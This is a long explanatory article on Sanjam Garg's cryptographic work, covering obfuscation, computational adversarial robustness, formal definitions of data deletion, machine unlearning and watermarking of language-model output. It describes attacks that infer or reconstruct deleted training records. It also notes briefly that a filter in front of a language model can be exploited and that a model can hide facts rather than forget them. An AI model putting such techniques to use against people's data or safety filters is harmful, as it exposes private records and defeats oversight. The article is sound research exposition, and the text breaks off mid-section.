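# Sanjam Garg's cryptographic work on watermarking AI content and data deletion

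## Sanjam Garg and the cryptographic way of defining security

Sanjam Garg is a cryptographer and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He became known for his work on hiding the inner workings of computer programs. Since 2019, he and various co-authors have also applied cryptographic methods to machine learning and personal data. Their papers cover watermarks (hidden signals in an AI system's output that an algorithm can detect), the deletion of personal data, machine unlearning (changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples), and proofs of how a developer trained a model.

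Laws in the European Union, Argentina and California recognise a person's right to have data deleted. But Garg (2020) remarked in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that most discussion of that right offers only an intuitive idea of what deletion is. Cryptographers once had the same trouble with the word "secure". They came to write an exact definition and then prove that a system meets it, and Garg and his co-authors apply the same method to AI.

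### From program obfuscation to machine learning

Garg earned his undergraduate degree at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, in 2008 and his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2013, according to the biography accompanying *Can Your LLM Keep a Secret?*, a talk by Fairoze, Garg and Lu (2026). His dissertation, "Candidate Multilinear Maps", won the Association for Computing Machinery's 2013 doctoral dissertation award (ACM, *Sanjam Garg*). In May 2021 he joined NTT Research's cryptography laboratory as a senior scientist. The Stanford ISL Colloquium (2026) listed him as an associate professor at Berkeley when he spoke at Stanford that May. The author list for Fairoze, Garg and Lu (2026) gives him a second affiliation, with the company Carabid, Inc.

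His best-known paper concerns indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a way of scrambling a program so that it still runs but its code gives away very little. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Seven researchers proposed this goal in 2001, after proving that a stronger one, hiding everything except a program's outputs, is impossible in general. Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published the first candidate in 2013, and IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2013 Award* later honoured it. The evidence for its security was only heuristic, and it relied on multilinear maps, a tool for computing with hidden values. Within a few years other researchers showed that those maps were insecure, as Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown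 Jewel' of Cryptography* (2020) recounts. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) then built iO from four long-studied assumptions in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. A quantum computer would break one of the four, and nobody has a quantum-resistant version on equally good foundations, according to Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026) in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*. Practical use is also far off, since the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to Vitalik Buterin (2026) in *Obfuscation (Part II)*.

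Garg has said little about AI in his own name. In an interview for NTT Research's *Dr. Sanjam Garg* page, he talked about the foundations of cryptography and new uses for it, and AI did not come up. In a video introduced on that page, he spoke of a widespread loss of control over data and called advanced cryptography "central in bringing the control back in the hands of the consumer." His July 2026 public lecture, Bay Area Science's *Encrypting to a Mathematical Fact*, was about encryption, and the 2026 talk on language models was joint work. His views on AI are therefore known mainly from joint papers, where readers cannot separate his opinions from his co-authors'.

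### Defining an attack before ruling it out

Those papers share a method. The researchers state what an attacker may see and do, and exactly what counts as success. They then prove that any efficient attacker with a real chance of success would also yield an efficient way to solve some problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length (polynomial time). The conclusion always depends on that problem being hard, and what happened to the early iO candidates shows how much this condition matters.

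Cryptographers define how small an attacker's chance of success must be in terms of a security parameter, written λ, which sets the length of the keys. If a key consists of λ random bits, a single guess is right with probability 2^−λ, which for λ = 128 is about 3 in 10^39. This probability is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ as λ grows. A probability of 1/λ² is not negligible, because at λ = 128 it is about 1 in 16,000, and an attacker with a fast computer can try 16,000 times.

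Many definitions require that two situations look alike, and a distinguisher is the algorithm that puts this to the test. It receives one object and outputs 0 or 1 as its guess about where the object came from. Take two programs, one computing (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b². They always agree, so a good obfuscator O must make their scrambled versions look alike, and for every efficient distinguisher D

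|Pr[D(O(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(O(P₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

If a distinguisher outputs 1 on 70% of the scrambled versions of one program and on 40% of the other's, its advantage is 0.3 and the obfuscator has failed. Miles, Sahai and Zhandry (2016) broke several iO candidates with this kind of algorithm. Their paper, *Annihilation attacks for multilinear maps*, gave two simple equivalent programs and an efficient way to tell their obfuscations apart. The broken schemes were built on multilinear maps that Garg had designed with Gentry and Halevi.

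For more complicated systems, it is often easier to describe perfect behaviour. Cryptographers imagine a trusted third party who sees everyone's messages and responds honestly, then look for a way to get the same result without needing one, as Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation*. Suppose two colleagues want to know which of them earns more. In the ideal world, each tells an honest friend their salary, and the friend announces only the name of the higher earner. In the real world, they exchange encrypted messages. The real protocol is secure if everything an attacker sees could have been produced from the friend's announcement and what the attacker already knew, so that no distinguisher can tell the two worlds apart. For data deletion, the ideal world is one in which the person never supplied the data.

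The security of digital signatures is a standard example of a definition by game. The signer has a secret key for making signatures, and everyone else has a public key for checking them. A phone uses its maker's public key to check an update before installing it. In the security game, the attacker holds the public key and may ask for signatures on any messages he likes. He wins if he produces a valid signature on a message he never asked to have signed. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker wins with negligible probability.

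An error-correcting code protects a message against damage by adding redundancy. A simple code writes each bit five times, so that 1 becomes 11111, and decodes by majority vote. The decoder still reads 1 if two of the five bits are flipped, but reads 0 if three are. Better codes lengthen the message by only a constant factor and can still correct errors in a constant fraction of the encoded bits.

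Unlike these tools, differential privacy needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power. It guarantees that changing one person's data barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's output. In the basic version, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^ε, for a chosen number ε. For example, in a survey on tax evasion, each respondent might secretly toss a coin. On heads he answers truthfully, and on tails he tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves much, but if 40% of a large sample say "yes", the statistician can work out that about 30% are evaders. The research company Galois likewise notes in its *Q&A* (2024) that the noise lets individuals plausibly deny their input while the overall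 trend survives. The guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because ε is an ordinary number rather than a negligible one, which would make the survey useless.

### Adversarial examples that exist but that nobody can find

An image classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still make a mistake when someone alters a few pixels. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust if it resists such small changes. Proofs of robustness had aimed to show that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of the input. Cryptographers require less of a signature scheme. A forged signature always exists, since it is only a string of bits, but the signer is protected because it is hard to find.

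Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether classifiers could have the same kind of protection. They proved that it fails in one setting. Suppose that an input has n statistically independent coordinates, that distance is the number of coordinates changed (Hamming distance), and that the classifier already errs on some constant fraction of inputs. Then an efficient attacker can make almost any input misclassified by changing on the order of √n coordinates, which is on the order of a thousand for an input with a million. The attacker does not need to see inside the classifier, only to query it and the true labelling and to draw fresh inputs. They proved a similar result for tampering with training data, where the attacker only needs to replace about √m of m examples with other, correctly labelled ones.

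The independence condition does not hold for photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other. A year later the same two researchers, with Garg and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, found a positive answer for data of a special form. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input x with its label y, and gives all three to the attacker, who may query the classifier, draw more examples and change up to b bits of x. The attacker wins if the classifier then outputs a wrong label. The classifier may also output a special symbol, ★, to signal tampering, and the attacker loses if the change triggers it. On an untouched input, ★ counts as an ordinary error. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every efficient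 attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount.

The construction can start from any classifier h that makes few mistakes on ordinary inputs but that small changes often fool. Garg and colleagues wrap the original problem in a new one, whose examples come about as follows:

1. Draw an input x and its label y from the original problem.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys for this one input, and sign x with the secret key to get a short signature σ.
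3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which gives a string of n bits.
4. Output x, σ and the encoded key together as the new input. The label is still y.

The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid it outputs h(x), and otherwise ★.

Suppose an efficient attacker wants a wrong label for an input that h gets right. He has to change x, which invalidates the old signature, and he can't feasibly forge a new one under the same key. He could try to generate his own key pair, sign the altered x and swap in his own public key. The code prevents this because the decoder still recovers the original key unless he changes a constant fraction of the n bits, which his budget does not allow. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find an adversarial example for h and try all possible signatures until one passes. Since signatures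 are short, the extra change is small. If h errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and small changes can fool it on 90%, the error rate stays at about 2% against an efficient attacker but reaches at least 90% against an unbounded one.

The proof assumes exponentially hard one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), which give short enough signatures. The result gets stronger with a suitable starting problem. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, and separately Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, had constructed problems for which every efficient learning algorithm produces a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power can almost always fool. Such a problem, wrapped in the same way, still has a classifier that is robust against efficient attackers.

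The symbol ★ makes the defender's task easier, but any change to x, however harmless, leads to a refusal, and a self-driving car cannot refuse to read a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore give another construction in which the classifier must always answer 0 or 1, and the label is the validity of a signature. Inputs labelled 1 carry n copies of a valid signature, inputs labelled 0 carry n copies of an invalid string, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker must spoil all n copies, which exceeds his budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but he has to forge it. Efficient attackers therefore succeed with negligible probability, while an unbounded attacker succeeds half the time, which makes the classifier no better than chance. Unlike the earlier construction, this one cannot be wrapped around an arbitrary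 problem.

### What the gap requires, and where it stops

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, a computationally hard problem must exist. To prove this, they train the classifier, draw a test input, and write a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when some nearby input gets a wrong label. If unbounded attackers succeed with probability β and efficient attackers with probability at most α, then the formula has a solution with probability at least β, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most α. Combining many such formulas widens this gap until nearly every combined formula has a solution and efficient algorithms almost never find one. The proof works when examples can be generated and distances checked efficiently, and the original gap is at least one over some polynomial.

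So if such puzzles were easy on average, computational robustness of this kind could not exist. However, the construction needs one-way functions, while the converse yields only hard puzzles. A one-way function would let someone generate a puzzle together with its solution, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether a robustness gap implies this too.

The larger limit is that the learning task is artificial. Photographs and sentences do not come with a signature and an encoded key, so the theorem does not make ordinary image or language models robust. Inside the wrapped problem, h is as fragile as before, and all the protection comes from the added bits. That protection depends entirely on limiting how much of the input an attacker can change, because anyone can generate a pair of keys, and an attacker who could replace the whole input could sign anything. Garg and colleagues acknowledge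 that a reader might call the example ad hoc, and they list image classification among the open problems. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all. That seems a fair description of their result, which shows that such help is possible.

Researchers have continued to treat attackers on machine learning as computationally bounded. The Strachey Lecture *Privacy, Verification, Robustness* (2025) at Oxford applied this approach to privacy, correctness and robustness across the stages of building a model, and Garg's later work includes watermarks that embed digital signatures in generated text. Limits on computation can also hurt the defender. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a lightweight filter in front of a powerful language model has inherent weaknesses, because an attacker can exploit the difference in computing power between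 the two.

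## Defining data deletion, and testing it on trained models

Erasing a file does not always erase the information in it. If a server stores its users' files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can show how large the file was, and perhaps whose it was. A statistic or trained model computed from the file may preserve much more. In *Formalizing Data Deletion*, presented at Eurocrypt in 2020, Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan defined what deletion should achieve when an organisation sincerely wants to forget someone's data. Everything should look as if the organisation had never received the data.

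### Two runs of the same system

The definition has three parties. X is the data collector, which can be any organisation or system that stores and processes people's data. Y is the deletion requester, which can stand for one person, one of the many photographs a user uploaded, or a thousand users who all want their data deleted. Z is everyone else, including ordinary customers and a possible attacker, who may tell Y what to send and when.

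The real run goes as follows:

1. Y and Z exchange messages with X, which cannot tell which of the two it is dealing with.
2. Y asks X to delete everything that Y has sent.
3. The run ends, leaving two things to examine: X's memory, and Z's view, which includes every message between Z and X.

The ideal run is the same except that Y stays silent throughout. X is deletion-compliant if, for every efficient Y and Z and every distinguisher D,

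|Pr[D(memory of X, view of Z) = 1 in the real run] − Pr[D(memory of X, view of Z) = 1 in the ideal run]| ≤ negl(λ).

The distinguisher D may have unlimited computing power. A weaker version of the definition considers only efficient distinguishers, and a stronger one requires the difference to be exactly zero.

Suppose a shop numbers its accounts consecutively and has 500 customers. Y opens an account, then Z opens one, and then Y asks the shop to delete his. Even if the shop wipes Y's record completely, it fails the test, because Z holds account number 502 in the real run and 501 in the ideal run.

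Since Z's view counts, X must not reveal Y's data to anyone, even before Y asks for deletion. Garg and his co-authors defend this requirement by arguing that a collector who has passed data on can no longer make sure it disappears everywhere. Their critics object to this point.

The definition assumes that the collector X is honest. It is meant to guide a collector who intends to comply, not to help a user catch one who cheats. No general method could detect all cheating, because a dishonest collector can always keep a secret copy and otherwise act as an honest one would. Proofs of deletion may be possible in special settings, such as when the collector has limited storage or the data is in quantum form. The definition applies only after a collector has decided to grant a request, and it does not cover which requests a collector should grant.

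Y may receive messages from Z but may not send any back. Because of this rule, X doesn't have to trace connections that only the user knows about. For example, X might give each user a pseudonym computed from their name with a secret key. A user registers under her real name, receives the pseudonym "pd", opens a second account under the name "pd", and then asks X to delete only the first account. X still stores "pd" and can use its key to recover her name from it, but it could not have known that the second account was hers. Under the rule, Y must request the deletion of everything it sent, so X has to comply only if she asks it to delete both accounts.

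*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which Vasudevan co-wrote, closed a loophole in the original model. That model gave X random bits that it could reread at any time but that did not count as part of its memory. A collector could therefore encrypt all its records, using those bits as the key, and delete nothing. In the corrected model, X can read each random bit only once, so it has to store any key it wants to reuse in its memory, where the distinguisher will see it.

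### Storage, passwords and outsourcing

Ordinary databases can fail the test too. Many programs keep records in a hash table and often delete a record by marking its slot with a special value, a "tombstone", which shows that something used to be there. A history-independent data structure avoids this because its layout in memory depends only on its current contents, not on the operations that produced them. An alphabetical list is a simple example, since adding "Baker" and then removing it leaves the same list as before.

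Garg and his co-authors build a storage service on such a structure and find that it also needs authentication. Otherwise Z could look up Y's data and remember it after the deletion. Even without a lookup function, Z could store an item in Y's name, and when Y later asked for deletion, the item would vanish in the real run but remain in the ideal one. A password does not prevent this, because Z may already know it, so the service generates a fresh random string of λ bits for each upload, returns it to the uploader, and requires it for any lookup or deletion. Z can then interfere only by guessing a string, which succeeds with negligible probability, so the service is deletion-compliant.

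A company that rents its storage from a larger one cannot meet the definition, because it hands its users' data to an outsider. A conditional version of the definition covers such cases. The company keeps only an index, with a random name and access string for each item, and forwards every deletion request to its supplier. If the outside world, including the supplier, also deletes properly, the combined memories of the company and the outside world look as if Y had never sent anything. So if the data still turns up somewhere, the fault lies outside the company. Godin and Lamontagne, in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, find this unsatisfactory because it requires good behaviour from Z, the party meant to represent the attacker.

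### How the error grows with the number of deletions

Suppose a research institute has computed a summary of its volunteers' records and one volunteer withdraws. If the summary is differentially private, with parameter ε, the institute may not have to recompute anything, because one person's record hardly affected the summary.

The timing of the computation can still give the volunteer away. If the institute always computed the summary on receiving its thousandth record, Z could send 999 records and wait. The summary would exist in the real run, where Y supplies the last record, but not in the ideal run. The institute therefore picks a secret threshold at random from the λ whole numbers between λ + 1 and 2λ. When it holds that many records, it summarises a random λ of them. For all but at most one of the possible thresholds in the real run, there is a matching threshold in the ideal run that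 leads to nearly the same result. The exceptional one comes up with probability 1/λ, so the error for one deletion is at most

ε + 1/λ + a negligible term.

This is a bound on the distinguisher's advantage. It is not negligible, so the institute satisfies the definition only approximately.

The error for k deletions is at most k times the error for one, provided that the requesters act independently and none of them reacts to what the institute told another. The proof removes the requesters from the real run one at a time. Each removal changes the outcome by at most the error for one deletion, and after k removals the real run has become the ideal run.

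With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1,000, the bound is 0.011 for one deletion. Someone guessing which of two equally likely runs took place would be right at most 50.55% of the time. For fifty deletions the bound is 0.55, and the guess could be right up to 77.5% of the time, which is a weak guarantee. The true leakage may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The institute could lower the bound for fifty deletions to 0.05 by using ε = 0.0005 and λ = 2,000, but this would make the summary noisier.

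Garg and his co-authors treat trained models similarly, borrowing a definition of exact unlearning from Antonio Ginart and colleagues. After a deletion, the model must have the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch without the deleted record. Retraining always achieves this, and some methods, such as k-means clustering, have faster ways to do it. The collector defined by Garg's team gathers records until it reaches a secret threshold, trains a model, and applies the unlearning procedure whenever someone withdraws. The error for one deletion is at most 1/λ plus a negligible term. There is no ε, because the unlearning is exact.

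However, this collector never uses its model to answer queries because, as Godin and Lamontagne note, public predictions could leak Y's data to Z. People who send in records receive only random keys, and the model stays in the collector's memory. The theorem therefore covers storing and updating a model but not answering queries with it, which deployed models do.

### What a model reveals by forgetting

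An outsider who can query a model before and after a deletion may learn more than he could from either version alone. Suppose a system reports only the total of its employees' salaries. If the total falls from 612,000 to 561,000 when one employee's record is deleted, that employee earned 51,000. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) examined this problem for trained models in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*. They deleted records by retraining from scratch, so imperfect unlearning cannot explain their results.

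They first defined a game for deletion inference, which means working out which record was deleted. The attacker receives two random records from the training set and queries the model. The challenger deletes one of the two at random and retrains the model. The attacker then queries the new model and guesses which record is missing, where a blind guess would be right half the time.

The attack is simple. A model usually fits its training data better than other data, so its error on the deleted record tends to rise. The attacker compares how much the error on each record has changed and picks the one with the larger increase. If he does not know the correct labels, he picks the record for which the prediction itself moved more. Gao and colleagues played the game 1,000 times for each combination of model and dataset. With known labels, the attacker guessed correctly at these rates:

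| Type of model | House prices | Diabetes progression | Breast cancer diagnosis | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 99.8% | 99.8% | 69.1% | 72.9% |
| Support vector machine | 93.9% | 99.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 80.4% | 72.2% | 83.5% | 62.5% |

The first two tasks are regression, where the model predicts a number, and the other two are classification. All four datasets are small, with 442 to 5,000 records. Neural networks leaked less than decision trees but were not safe. In a larger test, Gao and colleagues trained image classifiers on 15,000 to 29,540 pictures and removed 100 at a time. Given one deleted and one remaining picture, the attacker could still usually tell which one had been deleted.

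Sometimes the attacker can reconstruct the record without seeing any candidates. One experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labelled each new handwritten symbol with the language of the most similar symbol in its training set. The attacker submitted his own symbols before and after the deletion and kept those whose predicted language had changed, since the deleted symbol had probably been their nearest neighbour. He then built an image by setting each pixel to the value that most of the kept symbols shared. Gao and colleagues count 40 of 100 deleted symbols as reconstructed. The classifier gave the right language for 35 of those 40 reconstructions, compared with one when the attacker had to work without the deletion.

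The language models in these experiments were also simple. A bigram model estimates how likely each word is to follow the one before it, and a trigram model uses the previous two words. Gao and colleagues trained both on about 42,000 sentences, then deleted one sentence. The attacker looked for word sequences whose probability had fallen and joined the ones that overlapped. This recovered the exact sentence in 62% of trials with the bigram model and 97.3% with the trigram model.

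These percentages do not apply to large language models, which do not store a separate probability for every short sequence of words. The deletion was also the only change between the two versions, which is unusual. A company that adds and removes thousands of records in one update would probably reveal less. But a real attacker may be looking for a particular person and already know a good deal about them, while the attackers in these games had little background knowledge.

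The original definition rules out all these attacks, because Z's view includes the model's answers. But it also requires X to hide that any deletion took place, which is often unnecessary. A redacted document, for example, shows that something is missing but can still keep the missing words secret. Gao and colleagues therefore propose weak deletion-compliance, which requires that when Y supplies two records and later deletes one, no efficient Z can tell which was deleted with more than a small advantage over guessing. They prove that this prevents deletion inference. It also prevents reconstruction, since an attacker who could reconstruct the deleted record could usually tell which of the two it was.

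Differential privacy with strict enough parameters satisfies the weak notion, but it makes training less efficient and requires more data. Gao and colleagues leave open whether more efficient methods would suffice. To define deletion, their notion must also be paired with a requirement that X actually remove the data, because it places no condition on X's memory. A collector who ignored every request would satisfy it, since Z would see the same answers whichever record Y had asked X to delete.

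### Deletion without secrecy

Godin and Lamontagne argue that deletion and privacy are separate goals and that the original definition wrongly combines them. Under that definition, X fails if it reveals even a single bit about Y to anyone else. This excludes social networks, messaging services and every other system whose purpose is to show users each other's data, even if the system deletes a post promptly and completely when its author asks.

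Godin and Lamontagne's alternative compares X's memory with the output of a simulator, an algorithm that sees only the messages between X and Z. If the simulator can produce something indistinguishable from X's memory after the deletion, then X retains nothing about Y beyond what those messages contain. For example, a public message board that stores its posts in a history-independent list meets this definition. The simulator starts with an empty list, replays Z's posts and deletions, and ends with the same list as the real board. They also prove that a collector who satisfies their definition and keeps Y's data private from Z satisfies the original one. Both they and Gao and colleagues use the name "weak deletion-compliance", but for different notions. Cohen and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling Godin and Lamontagne's notion simulatable deletion.

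The weakness of this approach is that X may keep anything it has shown to someone else. A message board that records who has read what would not have to delete a post once another user had read it. A collector could publish its entire memory and satisfy the definition without deleting anything. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this and reply that their definition is for honest collectors, who would not do that. But a message board with read receipts is an ordinary design, and an honest operator could conclude from the definition that he need not delete the posts.

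Cohen and colleagues propose an intermediate definition called deletion-as-control. X may use and share a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, X's memory must have a plausible explanation in which she never took part. To test this, they replay to X exactly the messages that everyone else sent in the real run, without hers, and a simulator chooses new random bits for X. These bits must be distributed almost like genuine random bits and, except with small probability, must lead X to the same memory as in the real run. If Bob copied Alice's post onto a message board before she deleted it, X may keep Bob's copy because it is one of his messages, but X must delete her original, even if a thousand people have read it.

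This definition gives sensible results in all four cases Cohen and colleagues consider: private cloud storage, a public message board, a model trained once on a batch of data, and a telephone directory that publishes usage statistics. The original definition excludes the message board and the directory. Simulatable deletion imposes a real requirement only on cloud storage.

Deletion-as-control does not protect secrets, because it allows an attacker to learn everything about a person's data before she deletes it. Retraining from scratch with history-independent storage satisfies the definition, yet the attacks by Gao and colleagues succeeded against retrained models. This lack of secrecy hardly matters for a public message board, where everyone could read the posts anyway, but it is a serious problem for a model trained on medical records. The original, stricter definition seems right for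 such a model.

Deletion-as-control also raises a difficulty with large groups. A differentially private model can satisfy it without any update, however many people withdraw. If everyone in the training set asked for deletion, the developer could keep a model that worked as well as before, whereas exact unlearning would leave one no better than an untrained model. Each person would still have a guarantee, but the guarantee for the group weakens in proportion to its size. Cohen and colleagues defend the definition by noting that privacy laws give the right of erasure to individuals. They accept that it is the wrong standard when a company collected the data without proper consent and should not profit from it at all.

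### Removing information or only hiding it

Definitions of machine unlearning also differ in what they compare with the retrained model. Some, including that of Ginart and colleagues, compare the system's internal state, while others compare only its outputs at one moment. Cohen and colleagues point out that the second kind does not constrain what the system does later. A collector could pass the test while keeping the deleted information internally, then publish it the next day.

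The difference matters for large language models, because a developer can train a model to stop stating a fact without removing the fact from its weights. Questioning the model cannot settle whether the information is gone or hidden, since both cases can produce the same answers. The definition by Garg and his co-authors distinguishes the two cases, because the weights are part of X's memory and a distinguisher may examine them in any way. However, their theorem on trained models requires unlearning that matches retraining exactly. Retraining a very large model for every request is impractical, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a faster method that only approximates retraining.

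Another weakness of approximate methods is that most definitions assume people decide what to delete without looking at the model. In practice, someone may request deletion because of something in the model's output about them. Cohen and colleagues construct a system that meets such a definition when the requests are fixed in advance, except with negligible probability, but fails completely when they depend on its earlier output. The system publishes a random string at the start and keeps a full record of later operations only if the first request contains that string. Requests fixed in advance are unlikely to contain it, but someone who has read the output can include it.

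## What a watermark can guarantee, and who can check it

A watermark is a trace that a provider deliberately leaves in a model's output, unlike the accidental traces of training data that made the deletion attacks possible. It lets someone later tell that a text or image came from the model. A provider could instead log everything its model produces, but the log would expose private conversations, and nobody can keep one for models that people run on their own computers. Developers can also train a classifier to recognise AI writing, but OpenAI withdrew its own because of low accuracy, and the task gets harder as models write more like people.

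*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) is the main reference for what watermarks should achieve. This survey by fourteen researchers, including Garg, was presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It defines the properties a watermark can have and explains which of them conflict.

### What the survey asks of a watermark

The provider generates content with a secret key, which determines the hidden signal. A detection algorithm tests whether content carries the signal, which is what a social network needs when looking for AI-generated misinformation. Someone who wants to blame a company for harmful output needs an attribution algorithm, which tests whether the content is exactly what the model produced. Some schemes also hide a message, such as the model's version number, and have a third algorithm to read it. Images have plenty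 of room for a message, but practical text watermarks rarely carry more than a few bits.

A watermark interferes with the model's random choices, which could make the output worse. To measure the change, Zhao and colleagues compare the probability of every possible response x from the model M and from its watermarked version W:

½ Σₓ |Pr[M(π) → x] − Pr[W(π) → x]|.

The distortion is the largest value of this sum over all prompts π (and all hidden messages, if there are any). If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the watermark changes this to 60% and 40%, the distortion is 0.1. A distortion-free watermark makes any single response indistinguishable from an ordinary one, but it can still do harm over many responses. Suppose the key determines which breed of dog an image model draws. If the key is chosen at random, each breed is as likely as before to appear in any one picture,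 but a user who asks for ten pictures with the same key might get ten poodles.

An undetectable watermark rules this out. No efficient distinguisher can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even if it sends many prompts and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. No efficient quality test can show a difference either, because such a test would be a distinguisher.

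The detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for every fixed text, at most a fraction ε of the possible keys would make it flag that text. This limit holds for every kind of writing, whereas a trained classifier can wrongly flag some kinds of writing more often than others.

False negatives depend on how much choice the model had. A model asked for the first ten digits of pi has only one right answer, so it has no choices in which to embed a signal. Provable guarantees therefore apply only to text that is unpredictable enough. Anyone claiming robustness must also state which edits the claim covers, since no watermark survives if someone discards the text and writes a new one.

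### Counting green tokens

The green-list watermark is a simple example. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The secret key, often combined with the preceding tokens, divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the provider makes the green ones somewhat more likely. The detector recomputes the colours and counts. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and G of the text's T tokens are green, the score is

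z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose γ = 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z ≈ 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. If every token independently had an even chance of being green, about one text in 75,000 would score this high. At that rate, a university that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 13.

Repetition breaks the independence assumption. If a text repeats the word "ha" 200 times, nearly all of its tokens have the same colour. Half of all keys would give it a z of about 14, so this simple test does not have a low false positive rate for every fixed text. In *Watermarking for Generative Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Mantri and Wang (2026) point out the same risk for human writing that is repetitive or whose topic has many green keywords. They also note that avoiding red tokens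 makes the model's writing worse.

### Why detection and attribution need separate algorithms

A low false positive rate does not rule out that someone could deliberately get a text flagged. To cover such attacks, the survey defines unforgeability through a game like the one for digital signatures. The attacker holds the attribution key and can ask the watermarked model any questions. The attacker wins if the attribution algorithm accepts content that does not match any of the model's responses word for word.

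No single detector can be both robust and unforgeable in this sense. Suppose a model writes a long report saying that a court acquitted a senator, and someone changes "acquitted" to "convicted". A robust detector must accept the edited report because only one word has changed, but an unforgeable one must reject it because the model didn't write that version. Zhao and colleagues avoid this conflict by running separate algorithms for detection and attribution on the same watermarked text. The detection algorithm accepts the edited report, correctly identifying it as largely AI-written, while the attribution algorithm rejects it, protecting the provider from blame for the false verdict.

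Neither algorithm settles who owns a work. A photographer might say she took a picture that a company says its model generated. The company could then reveal a key under which the picture carries a watermark. With many existing schemes this proves nothing, because the company could have constructed the key to fit the picture. The usual false positive guarantee does not rule this out, since it assumes the key was chosen independently of the content. For some schemes, the company can avoid the problem by publishing a commitment to its key beforehand, which binds the company to that key without revealing it.

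The survey also warns that a provider could hide a user's identifier in every image she generates. If she later posted one from an anonymous account, anyone with access to the detector could connect the account to her. Employers have already used small differences between copies of an email to find out who leaked it, and an undetectable watermark would make such tracking impossible to notice.

Watermarking open models is also an unsolved problem. Most watermarking schemes add the mark during generation, and people who run a model themselves can skip that step. Developers might instead train the watermark into the model's weights, but replacing a leaked key could then require retraining the model.

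### A signature hidden in the text

With a secret-key watermark, only the key holder can run the detector. A patient who wonders whether AI wrote the summary of her medical records would have to send the summary to the provider. A company accused in court of generating harmful text would be the only party able to check for its watermark. Publishing the key would let anyone check for the watermark, but it would also let anyone add the watermark to any text. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, avoid this by hiding in the text a digital signature that only the provider can make and anyone can check. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes this as the first publicly detectable scheme proposed.

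The signature has to be part of the wording, since a reader could simply cut off a string at the end. The provider generates the text as follows:

1. Let the model write a block of ℓ tokens as usual.
2. Compute a hash of the block, which is a short fingerprint, and sign it with the secret key.
3. Encode the signature with an error-correcting code, then mask the result with a second hash of the block so that its bits look random.
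4. Let the model write another block of ℓ tokens and use a third hash function to turn that block into a single bit. Keep the block if the bit matches the next bit of the masked signature. Otherwise, discard it and let the model try again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the text contains the whole signature.

Each block takes two attempts on average. Anyone can check a text by hashing the later blocks to read the bits, using the first block to remove the mask, correcting any errors and verifying the signature with the public key. The checker needs neither the model nor the prompt. A checker who doesn't know where the signature begins tries every position.

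Some text is so predictable that generating it again rarely changes the bit. In an example from Fairoze and colleagues, a sentence about the biggest Cretaceous meat-eater reaches "Tyrannosaurus", and the model will almost always write "Rex" next, whichever bit that gives. After a fixed number of attempts, the provider accepts a block with the wrong bit and relies on the error-correcting code to fix it. The code is included to handle these predictable passages, not to protect against later editing.

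### What the proof covers

Fairoze and colleagues assume that every block of ℓ tokens has min-entropy of at least α, meaning that no block has a probability above 2^−α, or about one in a million when α = 20. A random hash function then splits the blocks into two groups of nearly equal probability. For α = 20, all but about one in 500,000 hash functions put each group within about 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Since the masked bits look random, choosing a block to match the next bit is almost the same as sampling from the model normally.

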